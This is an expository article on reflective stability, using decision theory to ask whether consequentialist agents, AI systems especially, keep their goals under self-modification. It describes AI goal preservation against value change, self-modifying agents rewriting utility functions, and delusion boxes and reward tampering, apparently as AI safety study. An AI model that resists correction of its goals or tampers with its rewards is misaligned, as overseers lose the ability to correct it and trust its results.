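# Reflective stability of consequentialist agents under value revision

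## Lotteries, preferences and what it means to keep one's values

An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can decide who or what will choose in its place, it picks only successors that think as it does in that respect. The idea comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it bears on whether a machine that can rewrite its own program would leave its goals and safeguards alone. It also applies to a person who could take a drug that alters her desires, or to a founder who must name an heir. Changing one's values has consequences, because someone who wants different things will do different things. An agent that judges acts by their outcomes can therefore judge a change to its own values the same way. The tools for doing so come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, mostly from the part that deals with risk.

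### Lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is one of the possible final results of a choice. Suppose an agent will end the day with exactly one piece of fruit, either an apple, a banana or a citrus fruit. Its options rarely guarantee a particular fruit. Each option offers a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. One can write a lottery as a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. With the order apple, banana, citrus, the vector (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) stands for a 50% chance of the apple, 20% of the banana and 30% of the citrus fruit. The entries are never negative and always sum to one. A guaranteed banana is also a lottery, written (0, 1, 0). In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson applies the term to any option whose probabilities the agent knows or finds it suitable to act as if she knew, such as surgery that has succeeded for 99% of a million similar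 patients.

A mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their vectors, entry by entry. An equal mixture of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which is what the agent faces if a fair coin decides which of the two it gets. This assumes that the coin toss and the lottery after it can be treated as a single lottery. If so, £5,000 for three heads in a row is worth the same as £5,000 for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance of each is one in eight. Someone who enjoys or dreads gambling for its own sake may not value them equally. The assumption matters for value revision because choosing a successor is always a gamble in stages, first over which successor results and then over what it does.

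A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Let the apple have utility 1, the banana 0.75 and the citrus fruit 0. Then the lottery (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) has 0.7, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the second. An equal mixture of the two has expected utility 0.675, halfway between them. In general, the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its component lotteries, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture.

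We can get a number like 0.75 from the agent's own choices. We offer it either a banana for certain or a gamble between the apple and the citrus fruit, and raise the chance of the apple until the agent is indifferent between the two offers. If that happens at 0.75, Stefánsson explains, the banana lies three quarters of the way up the interval from the citrus fruit to the apple.

### The four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern

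In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences allow such numbers. For any lotteries L, M and N, their conditions, in a common modern version, are these:

- *Completeness*: the agent prefers L to M, or M to L, or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, it finds L at least as good as N.
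- *Independence*: mixing L and M with the same N, in the same proportions, never changes which of them the agent prefers.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks M strictly between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.

Their theorem applies to a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility to temperature, because the zero and unit of both scales can be chosen freely. Multiplying the fruit utilities by 100 and adding 20 gives 120, 95 and 20, and the agent still ranks every lottery the same way.

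The theorem doesn't require the agent to store or consult utilities. The utility function describes a pattern in the agent's preferences. Philosophers dispute whether utility also measures something real, such as strength of desire. On the cautious reading, which doesn't assume that it does, an agent undergoing value revision can keep its utility function as long as it goes on preferring the same lotteries, even if the function isn't written down anywhere inside it.

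Each condition has its critics. Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness perhaps the most questionable, because it requires the agent to compare even options it will never have to choose between. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to citrus fruit and citrus fruit to apples will pay a little for each swap, and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay that proposes a different foundation, objects that this is a problem only for an agent that cares about money. If the options are cities instead of fruit, the agent may be a traveller who enjoys going from one to the next in a circle and is happy to pay the fares.

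*Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) gives the standard argument for independence. An agent will get lottery N if a coin lands tails, and must say before the toss whether it would like L or M if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the answer makes no difference. If it lands heads, the agent faces a plain choice between L and M, and it seems only rational to answer as it would have without the coin.

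Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible, because many people think that no chance of winning £10 could justify a gamble that might kill them. But as Stefánsson observes, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, despite the small risk of death. An agent that really put survival above any sum of money would compare options first by the chance of survival and use money only to break ties. This is lexicographic expected utility, named for the way dictionaries order words, by the first letter and then by the next. Such an agent violates continuity but can still satisfy the other three conditions.

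### The triangle of lotteries

Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn in two dimensions. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, the citrus fruit, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best, the apple. The banana gets the remaining probability, so it needs no axis. Every lottery is a point in a triangle, and at each corner one of the three outcomes is certain.

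```
apple
|  \
|   / \
|  /     \
| /       / \
|/       /     \
|       /       / \
|      /       /     \
|     /       /       / \
|    /       /       /     \
+---/-------/-------/---------+
banana                   citrus
```

Moving up in the triangle shifts probability from banana to apple, and moving left shifts it from citrus to banana, so the agent likes both moves. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight segment between them. The triangle is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. With four outcomes the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and each further outcome adds a dimension.

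The slanting lines in the sketch are indifference lines, each of which joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. If x is the probability of the citrus fruit and y that of the apple, expected utility is y + 0.75(1 − x − y), or 0.75 + 0.25y − 0.75x. Setting this equal to a constant k and solving for y gives y = 3x + 4(k − 0.75), a straight line of slope 3. Changing k shifts the line without tilting it. For example, the lotteries (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both have expected utility 0.65, so they lie on the same line. EconPort's *Indifference curves and the "Fanning-Out" hypothesis* gives the general slope as the utility gap between the middle and worst outcomes divided by the gap between the best and the middle, which here is 0.75 / 0.25. The agent therefore accepts one more percentage point of citrus fruit only in return for three more of apple, which leaves four fewer for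 the banana.

Independence also implies straight, parallel indifference lines, without assuming any utilities. Suppose the agent finds L and M equally good. By independence, mixing each with L in the same proportions gives two equally good lotteries. The first is L itself, and the second can be any point between L and M, depending on the proportions. Every point on the segment from L to M is therefore as good as L, so the indifference line is straight. Mixing L and M with a third lottery N in the same proportions shrinks the segment and moves it towards N without changing its direction. Its ends remain equally good, so the indifference lines around N are parallel to those around L and M. The agent's preferences over the whole triangle therefore depend only on one slope and on which side of a line the agent prefers.

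### Three meanings of "consequentialist"

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Writers on artificial intelligence call an agent consequentialist if it chooses actions by the results it expects from them. A machine that ranks its actions by how many paperclips it expects them to produce is consequentialist in this sense, even if it has no view about right and wrong.

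*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses a much thinner notion of consequentialism. It defines a situation as an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action, and an agent as consequentialist if that list completely determines the probabilities with which it takes each action. Nothing outside the list can influence those probabilities, including who is asking, how the options came about or what the agent did earlier. The definition allows arbitrary rules, such as always taking the first action on the list, or assigning numbers to outcomes and picking the action whose expected value is closest to 12.

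The paperclip machine could choose by results and still fail this test, for example if it broke ties according to the weather. The agent that always takes the first action passes the test but pursues nothing. Verbeek's *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes* uses an intermediate notion, in which choice is forward-looking and the agent ignores considerations irrelevant to its values. This notion presupposes that the agent has values. The thinner notion is attractive to anyone who hopes to derive a utility function without assuming one, because it does not make that presupposition.

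Whether an agent meets the definition depends on what counts as an outcome. If an agent cares whether its apple was stolen, then "stolen apple" and "honestly acquired apple" have to be separate outcomes, or its choices will seem to depend on something other than the lotteries. But if theorists can split outcomes without limit, they can make almost any behaviour fit the definition.

### Revising values and keeping them

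A value revision is any change to what an agent pursues, whether made by the agent, by other people or through learning. A successor is whoever chooses next in the agent's place, including the agent's own later self. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes two attitudes an agent can take towards successors. A reflectively consistent agent approves of successors that think as it does, but may also approve of others. A reflectively stable agent will build only successors that think as it does. For example, an agent content with any good-enough result is consistent but not stable, since it may also approve of a successor that maximises.

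Usage of "reflectively consistent" varies. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, applies the term to agents that, other things being equal, will only turn themselves into designs like their own, which is closer to what Arbital calls stable. The article is about how agents with quite different properties can each want to stay as they are; a paperclip maximiser, for example, builds more paperclip maximisers. Stability is therefore no sign that an agent's values are good, and people who have to live with a badly designed agent might well prefer an unstable one.

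An agent can also be stable in some respects but not others. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) mentions causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes. The theory's best-known difficulty is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small visible prize alone. A causal decision theorist takes both the box and the small prize, because her choice can no longer change what is in the box. Before the prediction, however, she would rather become someone who leaves the small prize, because the predictor would then fill the box. She would still want money after this change, but she would decide differently.

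### Changing oneself and appointing a successor

Demski and colleagues treat a person or machine as a series of agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other in any of a given set of ways. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, so the same analysis covers an agent's trust in its later self and its trust in another agent.

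The fruit example shows why. Tomorrow the agent's later self will choose between an apple and a banana if a fair coin lands heads, and between a banana and an even gamble on apple or citrus fruit if it lands tails. A later self with today's utilities would take the apple on heads and the banana on tails, so keeping those utilities gives apple, banana and citrus the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). A later self that cared only for apples would take the apple on heads and the gamble on tails, which gives (0.75, 0, 0.25). By today's utilities the first lottery is worth 0.875 and the second 0.75, so the agent declines the change. The lotteries and their values would be the same if a deputy chose the fruit instead of a later self, so an agent whose choice depends only on the lotteries must choose the same way in both cases.

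The equivalence requires the world to respond to what the successor does, not to how it thinks. Demski and colleagues call this fairness, and argue that any proof that agents keep their properties has to assume some version of it, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying the same. An environment that penalised a program for being written in C++ rather than Python would be unfair in this sense. The fruit example also assumes that today's agent can calculate exactly what each successor would pick. This is unrealistic when the successor will know more or reason better, and the agent must then base its trust on the successor's general properties.

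The agent in the example turned down the change because it maximised expected utility. An agent with another rule, offered the same two lotteries, might have chosen the successor unlike itself. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't cover this directly, because they concern preferences between lotteries and don't involve successors. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* starts from succession instead, and proves that an agent must maximise expected utility in the lexicographic sense if its choices depend only on the available lotteries and it always picks a successor like itself. The more general question is which agents would choose to go on choosing as they do, and it also covers agents that learn, have gaps in their preferences or expect their values to change.

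## Gandhi and the pill that would make him want to kill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people, and he knows what it does. He expects that if he takes it, he will go on to murder people. He thinks that would be bad, so he refuses. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* pairs this story with one about a paperclip maximiser. The machine could rewrite itself to stop wanting paperclips, but its future self would then make fewer of them. Because it chooses the action that leads to the most paperclips, it doesn't rewrite itself.

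Neither agent has to value its own character. Gandhi can refuse purely for the sake of the people he would kill, and the machine needs no instruction to protect its program. Three premises are enough:

1. The agent judges every option by what it values now, including options that would change what it values.
2. It foresees what its changed self would do.
3. All things counted, it expects the change to lead to less of what it now values than staying as it is.

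The agent therefore ranks the change below staying as it is, and rejects it. The fruit chooser in the previous section reasoned the same way when it declined to become an agent that likes only apples.

The third premise depends on the offer as well as on the agent. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 100 million paperclips over the rest of its working life, and someone offers it 200 million ready-made ones if it turns itself into a staple maximiser. By its present values it should accept, as long as the staple maximiser won't melt the paperclips down for wire. The argument therefore supports stability only as a default, a qualification that Arbital's title includes.

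### Wanting to stay the same and managing it

The second premise requires the agent to understand how its own code is connected to what happens in the world, which Arbital calls big-picture understanding. A consequentialist agent with this understanding will want stable preferences, but it also needs skill to achieve them. A less advanced agent may not know which changes to its program lead to which outcomes. It would want to become more capable while keeping its preferences, but may not know how to do both. Until it learns how, it can keep its values only by being too cautious to modify itself.

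Gandhi's case is easy because he knows exactly what the pill does. He might well take a confidence pill if he didn't know it would also dull his horror of killing. An agent's values can therefore drift even if it wants to keep them, so such drift is not a counterexample to the claim that consequentialist agents want to preserve their values.

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The basic AI drives* (2008) describes tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains why keeping one's goals is among them. A system that improves its algorithms performs better for the rest of its existence, but if it subtly alters its goals in the process, it may act badly by its present standards for just as long. Its later versions will also modify themselves, so it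 has reason to state its present goals clearly for them to follow. Otherwise, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them through a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made goal preservation part of a broader thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence. Final goals are those an agent pursues for their own sake, and Bostrom calls their preservation "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This doesn't apply to subgoals, so Gandhi can call off a protest that isn't working without caring any less about preventing murder.

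Bostrom considers goal-content integrity to be, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself and move between machines has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions, and the third premise fails in each. An agent can gain by deleting part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter. An agent may also have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Omohundro's is an agent whose utility is the length of time that its stored utility function has the value zero, which it can best maximise by overwriting the stored function. An agent can also have reason to change its goals if other people care what they are, or can read them and respond with deals or threats.

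*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents a stricter version of the argument, in which a system purely fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can predict will alter that function. "Never" is too strong, since the paperclip machine would accept the staple bargain precisely because it is fixated on paperclips.

### The timing problem

Philosophers distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Someone who wants to count every blade of grass in a park and does so methodically is means-rational, whether or not the count is worth making. An ends-rational agent might well abandon a goal after deciding that it wasn't worth having. Bostrom and Omohundro want conclusions that hold for agents with almost any goals, so they can rely only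 on means-rationality.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In one of their cases, slightly simplified, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it unfinished. She did the painting that was due while she had the goal, and stopped only after losing it. According to Southan and colleagues, she was not means-irrational at any moment.

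The usual account of means-rationality gives them some support, because it concerns a person's attitudes at a single time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and doesn't intend that means. On the wide-scope reading, she can restore coherence by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. If a ruler believes he can stay in power only by killing a rival, rationality doesn't require him to intend the killing, because he can give up his plan to stay in power. Some philosophers object that these remedies are not equally rational. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes giving up the belief as less rational than the other two, but Marian gave up the end.

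The obvious reply is that Marian decides about the button on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall, just as Gandhi would decide whether to swallow the pill while he still opposed murder. Marian knows that the wall won't get painted unless she keeps her goal, yet she fails to take the step that would keep it.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to make sure it will later lack the means to its end, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. An agent that abandons a goal fails to achieve it only later, when it no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to achieve any goal it has at that time.

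This answer misplaces the irrationality. A person is means-irrational if she omits a means she believes necessary to her end, even if she achieves the end anyway. Marian could leave the button unpressed and still get a blue wall if a neighbour happened to finish the job. On the first day she intends the end, believes it depends on the button, and doesn't intend to press it, so her attitudes are incoherent at that time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does allow some delay in intending the means. A new doctoral student needn't already intend to submit her final paperwork, because she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. Marian knows she can't rely on her later self in this way. On the wide-scope reading, she would not be means-irrational if she had already given up on the wall when she decided about the button, but then she wouldn't be choosing to lose a goal she still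 had.

### Whose goal is it afterwards?

Another reply appeals to goals that extend into the future. Suppose two actions would each produce ten paperclips today, but one would also change the machine's goal to making cakes. A machine that counts only today's paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts all the paperclips that will ever exist will avoid the action that changes its goal.

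The same reasoning applies to Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she considers giving up this goal, and on Tuesday a friend will offer her cake. She will eat it if she keeps the goal and decline it if she gives the goal up. Judged by the goal she has on Monday, giving it up leads to one failure and keeping it leads to none.

Southan and colleagues count no failures in either case. On Tuesday Ronya would fail by the goal she used to have, but it would no longer be *her* goal. They think this applies to far-sighted agents as well as short-sighted ones. An agent can look ahead with its present goal in mind and still regard that goal's failure as irrelevant to a future in which it no longer has the goal.

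The disagreement is about what it takes to have a goal. Ronya might want to eat the cake that people offer her, or she might want to satisfy whatever goals she has at the time. If she has the first desire, giving up the goal on Monday will frustrate it. Gandhi's concern is clearly of the first kind, because the pill's victims would still die even if he no longer minded. If Ronya has only the second desire, she has no reason to keep any particular goal, and her best plan might be to adopt goals that are trivially easy to meet.

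Southan and colleagues define a goal as an end that the agent intends to bring about. They don't assume that the agent wants to be satisfied in the second way, or that it cares about its goal as Gandhi cares about murder. This thin definition makes their claim easier to defend, but it also means that we can infer much less from an agent's goal about what it will do.

Very short-sighted agents are an exception to the argument for stability. A machine that plans only two steps ahead can already predict that a new goal might make it take a worse second step, but it may still be indifferent to losing part of its goal. Suppose it wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect materials in the first step and make the paperclips in the second. If no killing it could carry out in the second step would increase its output, it will act the same way with or without its concern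 for human life, so dropping that concern in the first step doesn't make its plan any worse by its current goal. People nearby still have good reason to object, because the machine may keep acting after the second step, when killing could increase its output.

### What rationality requires and what a maximiser does

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually improves an agent's chances of achieving it and is usually rational. They deny only that abandoning the goal would be irrational, and they do not predict what any particular agent will do. Yet they also reject as false the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. That claim is about what agents are likely to do, so it could be true even if rationality permits them to abandon their goals. For example, most people keep their savings, even though rationality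 may permit them to give everything away.

Bostrom is interested in instrumental rationality mainly because it helps predict what different systems would do. He warns that questions about whether their behaviour is justified shouldn't make us overlook systems that fall short of our standards but are still very powerful. By definition, a paperclip maximiser takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. Even if a philosopher assured it that becoming a cake-maker would break no rule of rationality, it would refuse because it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. Its stability follows from how it chooses actions, so the timing problem doesn't affect it.

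The timing problem is more serious for anyone who infers from an agent's high intelligence alone that it will keep its goals. That inference also depends on an assumption about how goals guide the agent's choices. Southan and colleagues allow that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, for example if it turns out to care about things as humans do. But that reason would apply only to superintelligences that resemble humans in this way, while the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to apply to every likely superintelligence, however alien.

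### Desires drawn at random

Can we expect an agent to keep its desires if we know nothing about what they are? Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, approaches this question with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who maximises expected utility. Her desires assign a number to each of a finite set of worlds, or complete ways things might turn out. Gallow treats these numbers as random, under three main assumptions:

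- The expected value of the number is the same for every world.
- For each world, the number is as likely to exceed that expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes the others.

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that desires can be treated as random in this way, while acknowledging that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to perform it. Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either option in any one-off choice between two. A choice between keeping her desires and changing them is different because another choice follows it.

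In Gallow's example, Sia decides whether to keep her desires and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, her later self will choose *a*. Suppose she cares only about the prize. There is a 50% chance that she prefers *b*, in which case she has to keep her desires to get it. If she prefers *a*, she will get it either way, so she is indifferent between keeping and changing her desires. She has no reason to prefer the change in either case.

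Gallow then lets Sia care about the change itself. She now compares three worlds: she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If she keeps her desires, she can choose the better of the first two worlds, so she will change them only if the third is better than both. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the numbers for all three worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, and the probability that she keeps her desires is two thirds. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be ten elevenths.

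Two thirds may be too low for a more ordinary agent. Because the numbers are independent, whether Sia likes getting *a* with her old desires has no bearing on whether she would like getting *a* with new ones. If she instead cares mostly about the prize and only slightly, in a random direction, about whether her desires change, she will keep her desires whenever she prefers *b* and half the time when she prefers *a*. The probability that she keeps them then rises to about three quarters.

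Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia is more likely to choose an option than she would be if she picked at random from the list. She may still be unlikely to choose that option if the list is long. Gallow also distinguishes not wanting one's desires changed from wanting to retain them, and the result concerns the former. For example, if Sia dies, she fails to retain her desires without having changed them.

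The result also depends on the decision Sia faces, and Gallow doesn't estimate how often such decisions would arise. In some decisions, the best way to serve a goal is to give it up. Suppose Sia's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button gives her the goal of pressing the right one, and pressing the right gives her the goal of pressing the left. If she has three presses and uses the first on the right button, she keeps her present goal but will press the left button only once. If she presses the left button first, she loses her goal immediately but will press the left button twice.

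## A learning agent that can rewrite its own utility function

The button presser gives up its goal because it foresees which buttons its later selves will press and judges those presses by its current goal. Other agents might overlook how a rewrite affects their later behaviour, or judge the future by whatever goal they will have then. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare these designs in a mathematical model to make Omohundro's argument for goal preservation precise and find where it fails.

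### An agent that chooses its next policy

At each step, the agent in the model takes an action and receives a percept, which is what it then observes. Its history is the record of its actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and a belief gives the probability of each percept after a given history and action. The utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, so the agent receives some utility at every step. The agent multiplies later utility by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, utility one step away counts for 90% of its value and utility two steps away for 81%. The most discounted utility the agent can receive in total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general.

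Everitt and colleagues model each action as having two parts, what the agent does in the world and which policy it will follow at the next step. In a variant, the agent instead chooses its next utility function and then follows the best policy for that function. The agent can make any such change at any time, and it can keep its current policy or utility function by choosing it again.

A policy can prescribe different actions after different histories, so ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy. A chess program that plays differently after losing a hundred games may have followed the same policy throughout.

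Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the new position and a reward, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility at each step equals the latest reward. The agent then discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

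### Three ways of scoring the future

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function that it will have at that point.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on following its present policy even if it has just installed a different one.
- A *realistic* agent scores every step by its present utility function, and predicts what the policy it installs will actually do.

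In symbols, let h be the history once the current step is over. Let u and π be the present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones that the action installs. The value of an action is the expected value, over the possible percepts, of one of these sums:

```
hedonistic:   u′(h) + γ V(π, h)
ignorant:     u(h)  + γ V(π, h)
realistic:    u(h)  + γ V(π′, h)
```

V is the value of all later steps, which the agent scores in the same way. The hedonistic formula uses the present policy π, but replacing it with π′ wouldn't change the results below.

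Suppose the chess agent's discount factor is 0.9 and it gets a utility of 0.6 per step if it stays unchanged. All three formulas then give a value of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 for keeping its utility function. If the agent rewrites the function to always return 1, its later self has no reason to play well and gets only 0.2 per step as measured by the original function.

| Agent | Value of rewriting | Value of keeping |
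|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 | 6 |

The realistic agent still expects 0.6 at the first step, because its present policy picks the move that goes with the rewrite. The hedonistic agent types the command, the realistic agent doesn't, and the ignorant agent could do either.

The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes another kind of agent, which scores its whole life by the utility function it will have at the end. This agent would also gain from the rewrite if it still had the new function then.

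### The three theorems

A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install "always 1" at every step (Theorem 14). No utility function in the model exceeds 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). The rewriting policy reaches this maximum because it earns exactly 1 at every step, by the function in force at the time, whatever moves the agent makes on the board. Everitt and colleagues fear that such an agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. They add that it might equally not mind being shut down, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

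Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent. Take two policies that differ only in which policy they install after one particular history. The agent gives both the same value, for three reasons:

1. Both take the same action in the world, so the agent expects the same percepts.
2. The utility function ignores what the agent has installed, so both earn the same utility at this step.
3. The agent assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions, so it predicts the same future in both cases.

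An ignorant agent therefore has no motive to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so. It may rewrite itself by accident, as a Mars rover might if it drove into a rock without accounting for the damage to its own computer. Such an agent could know that it can change and have an accurate model of its own workings, but still choose actions by a formula that leaves them out.

According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by that function. The proof shows that each policy hands over to another that acts optimally:

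1. The first policy acts optimally, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy at some later step also does, and that it is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible percept.
3. After that percept the successor would do strictly worse than the original policy, and after any other percept it would do no better.
4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the successor's expected value is strictly lower than that of the original policy.
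5. Installing this successor would therefore be suboptimal, which contradicts the supposition that the present policy acts optimally.

For example, a successor might play as well as the original policy except after one reply, which the opponent has a 1% chance of making. After that reply, it would get 2 fewer units of utility than the original. With a discount factor of 0.9, installing the successor lowers expected utility by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. A perfect maximiser would reject the successor even though this loss is small.

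The third step depends on the fact that rewriting can't raise the highest value the agent can attain, at least in a model where a rewrite can't make its program faster or its memory larger. Whatever series of policies the agent goes through, one fixed policy could prescribe the same actions in the world after the same percepts.

The theorem restricts only how successors act, so it allows rewrites that don't change behavior. A realistic chess agent could halve all its utilities and keep playing the same way. The theorem also covers only the histories that the agent's own actions lead to. If the agent always opens with its king's pawn, it could install a successor that would play terribly after a queen's pawn opening without lowering its expected utility, because that situation would never arise. Everitt and colleagues say that such flaws should never affect what the agent does. They would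 matter if someone else opened with the queen's pawn and then handed the game to the successor.

### Beliefs and utilities that ignore the change

The theorems assume that beliefs and utility functions are *modification-independent*. This means that if two histories differ only in which policies or utility functions the agent installed, the agent earns the same utility in both, and each percept is as likely in one as in the other.

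Theorem 16 shows that a realistic agent doesn't need a utility function that punishes rewriting. Punishing all rewriting would also discourage useful changes, such as one that speeds up the program without altering its choices.

The assumption about beliefs is more restrictive. It means that nothing in the environment responds to the rewrite itself, which is a version of Demski and colleagues' fairness condition. This rules out the staple bargain, which rewards the change of goal itself. The model also excludes Gallow's two buttons, because this agent can combine any action in the world with any change to itself, or with none. Because the model excludes such cases, Everitt and colleagues can prove a result without exceptions that the informal argument supports only as a default.

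Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied a world in which the environment can read the agent's code but not alter it. In such a world, an agent can face what they call the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version in which an agent can get an extremely high reward by making itself unable to do anything further except some default action. If the agent in the example expects a value of 6 from staying as it is, and the gambit reliably gives it 1 per step forever, accepting is worth 10 by its present utility function, so it should accept, just as the paperclip machine should accept the staples. If it is wrong about the offer, it may end up with very little and be unable to do anything about it.

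### Changing the inputs instead of the goal

An agent can also keep its utility function and satisfy it without doing what its designers intended. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. They argue that an agent whose utility is a reward signal will use the box to give itself a constant reward of 1. When they also let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they find that in a special case this agent behaves exactly like one whose sole task is to preserve that code, since only the loss of its code could interrupt the reward. The agent has this weakness even though it evaluates the future realistically, by its present utility function and the code it will actually have. The realistic chess agent has the same weakness. It won't replace its utility function, but as Everitt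 and colleagues acknowledge, it might still tamper with the chess program so that it gets rewarded for games it hasn't won.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its observations by making utility depend on its model of the environment rather than directly on what it observes. In one of the paper's two examples, the agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts a variable in the environment. It averages 0.875 per step if it observes the variable, but only 0.5 if it permanently replaces its observations, because it then has to guess. It therefore leaves its observations alone. The examples don't prove that all such agents would do the same.

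Hibbard's Proposition 4 shows that the agent won't rewrite its utility function so that it would then want to delude itself, as long as it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. To be strictly better, a new policy would have to do strictly better than the old one after some percept. This is impossible because the old policy, by definition, picks the best combination of action and next policy after every percept. Like Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard assumes that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's program.

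The strict-improvement requirement follows the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is better. Hibbard finds the requirement reasonable because an agent has no reason to change without a gain. Everitt and colleagues object that it makes the result weaker than it looks. Hibbard shows that *one* optimal policy never modifies itself, while Theorem 16 covers all optimal policies, however they break ties. Hibbard's result even holds for ignorant agents. In the example, the ignorant agent scores both options at 6, so the requirement would make it stay as it is. But if it were offered a bonus of 0.01 to rewrite itself, it would accept and actually lose about 3.6. The realistic agent would turn down the same bonus because it foresees that loss.

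Hibbard argues that Proposition 4 doesn't prevent an agent from improving its predictions. An agent can't judge a better predictive model by looking forward with the old one. It has to learn the model by looking back over its history, and this learning is part of the agent's definition rather than a change it chooses. Hibbard's later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies the same distinction to values. Designers can give an agent a utility function that develops as its model of the world becomes more accurate, without the agent choosing to alter it.

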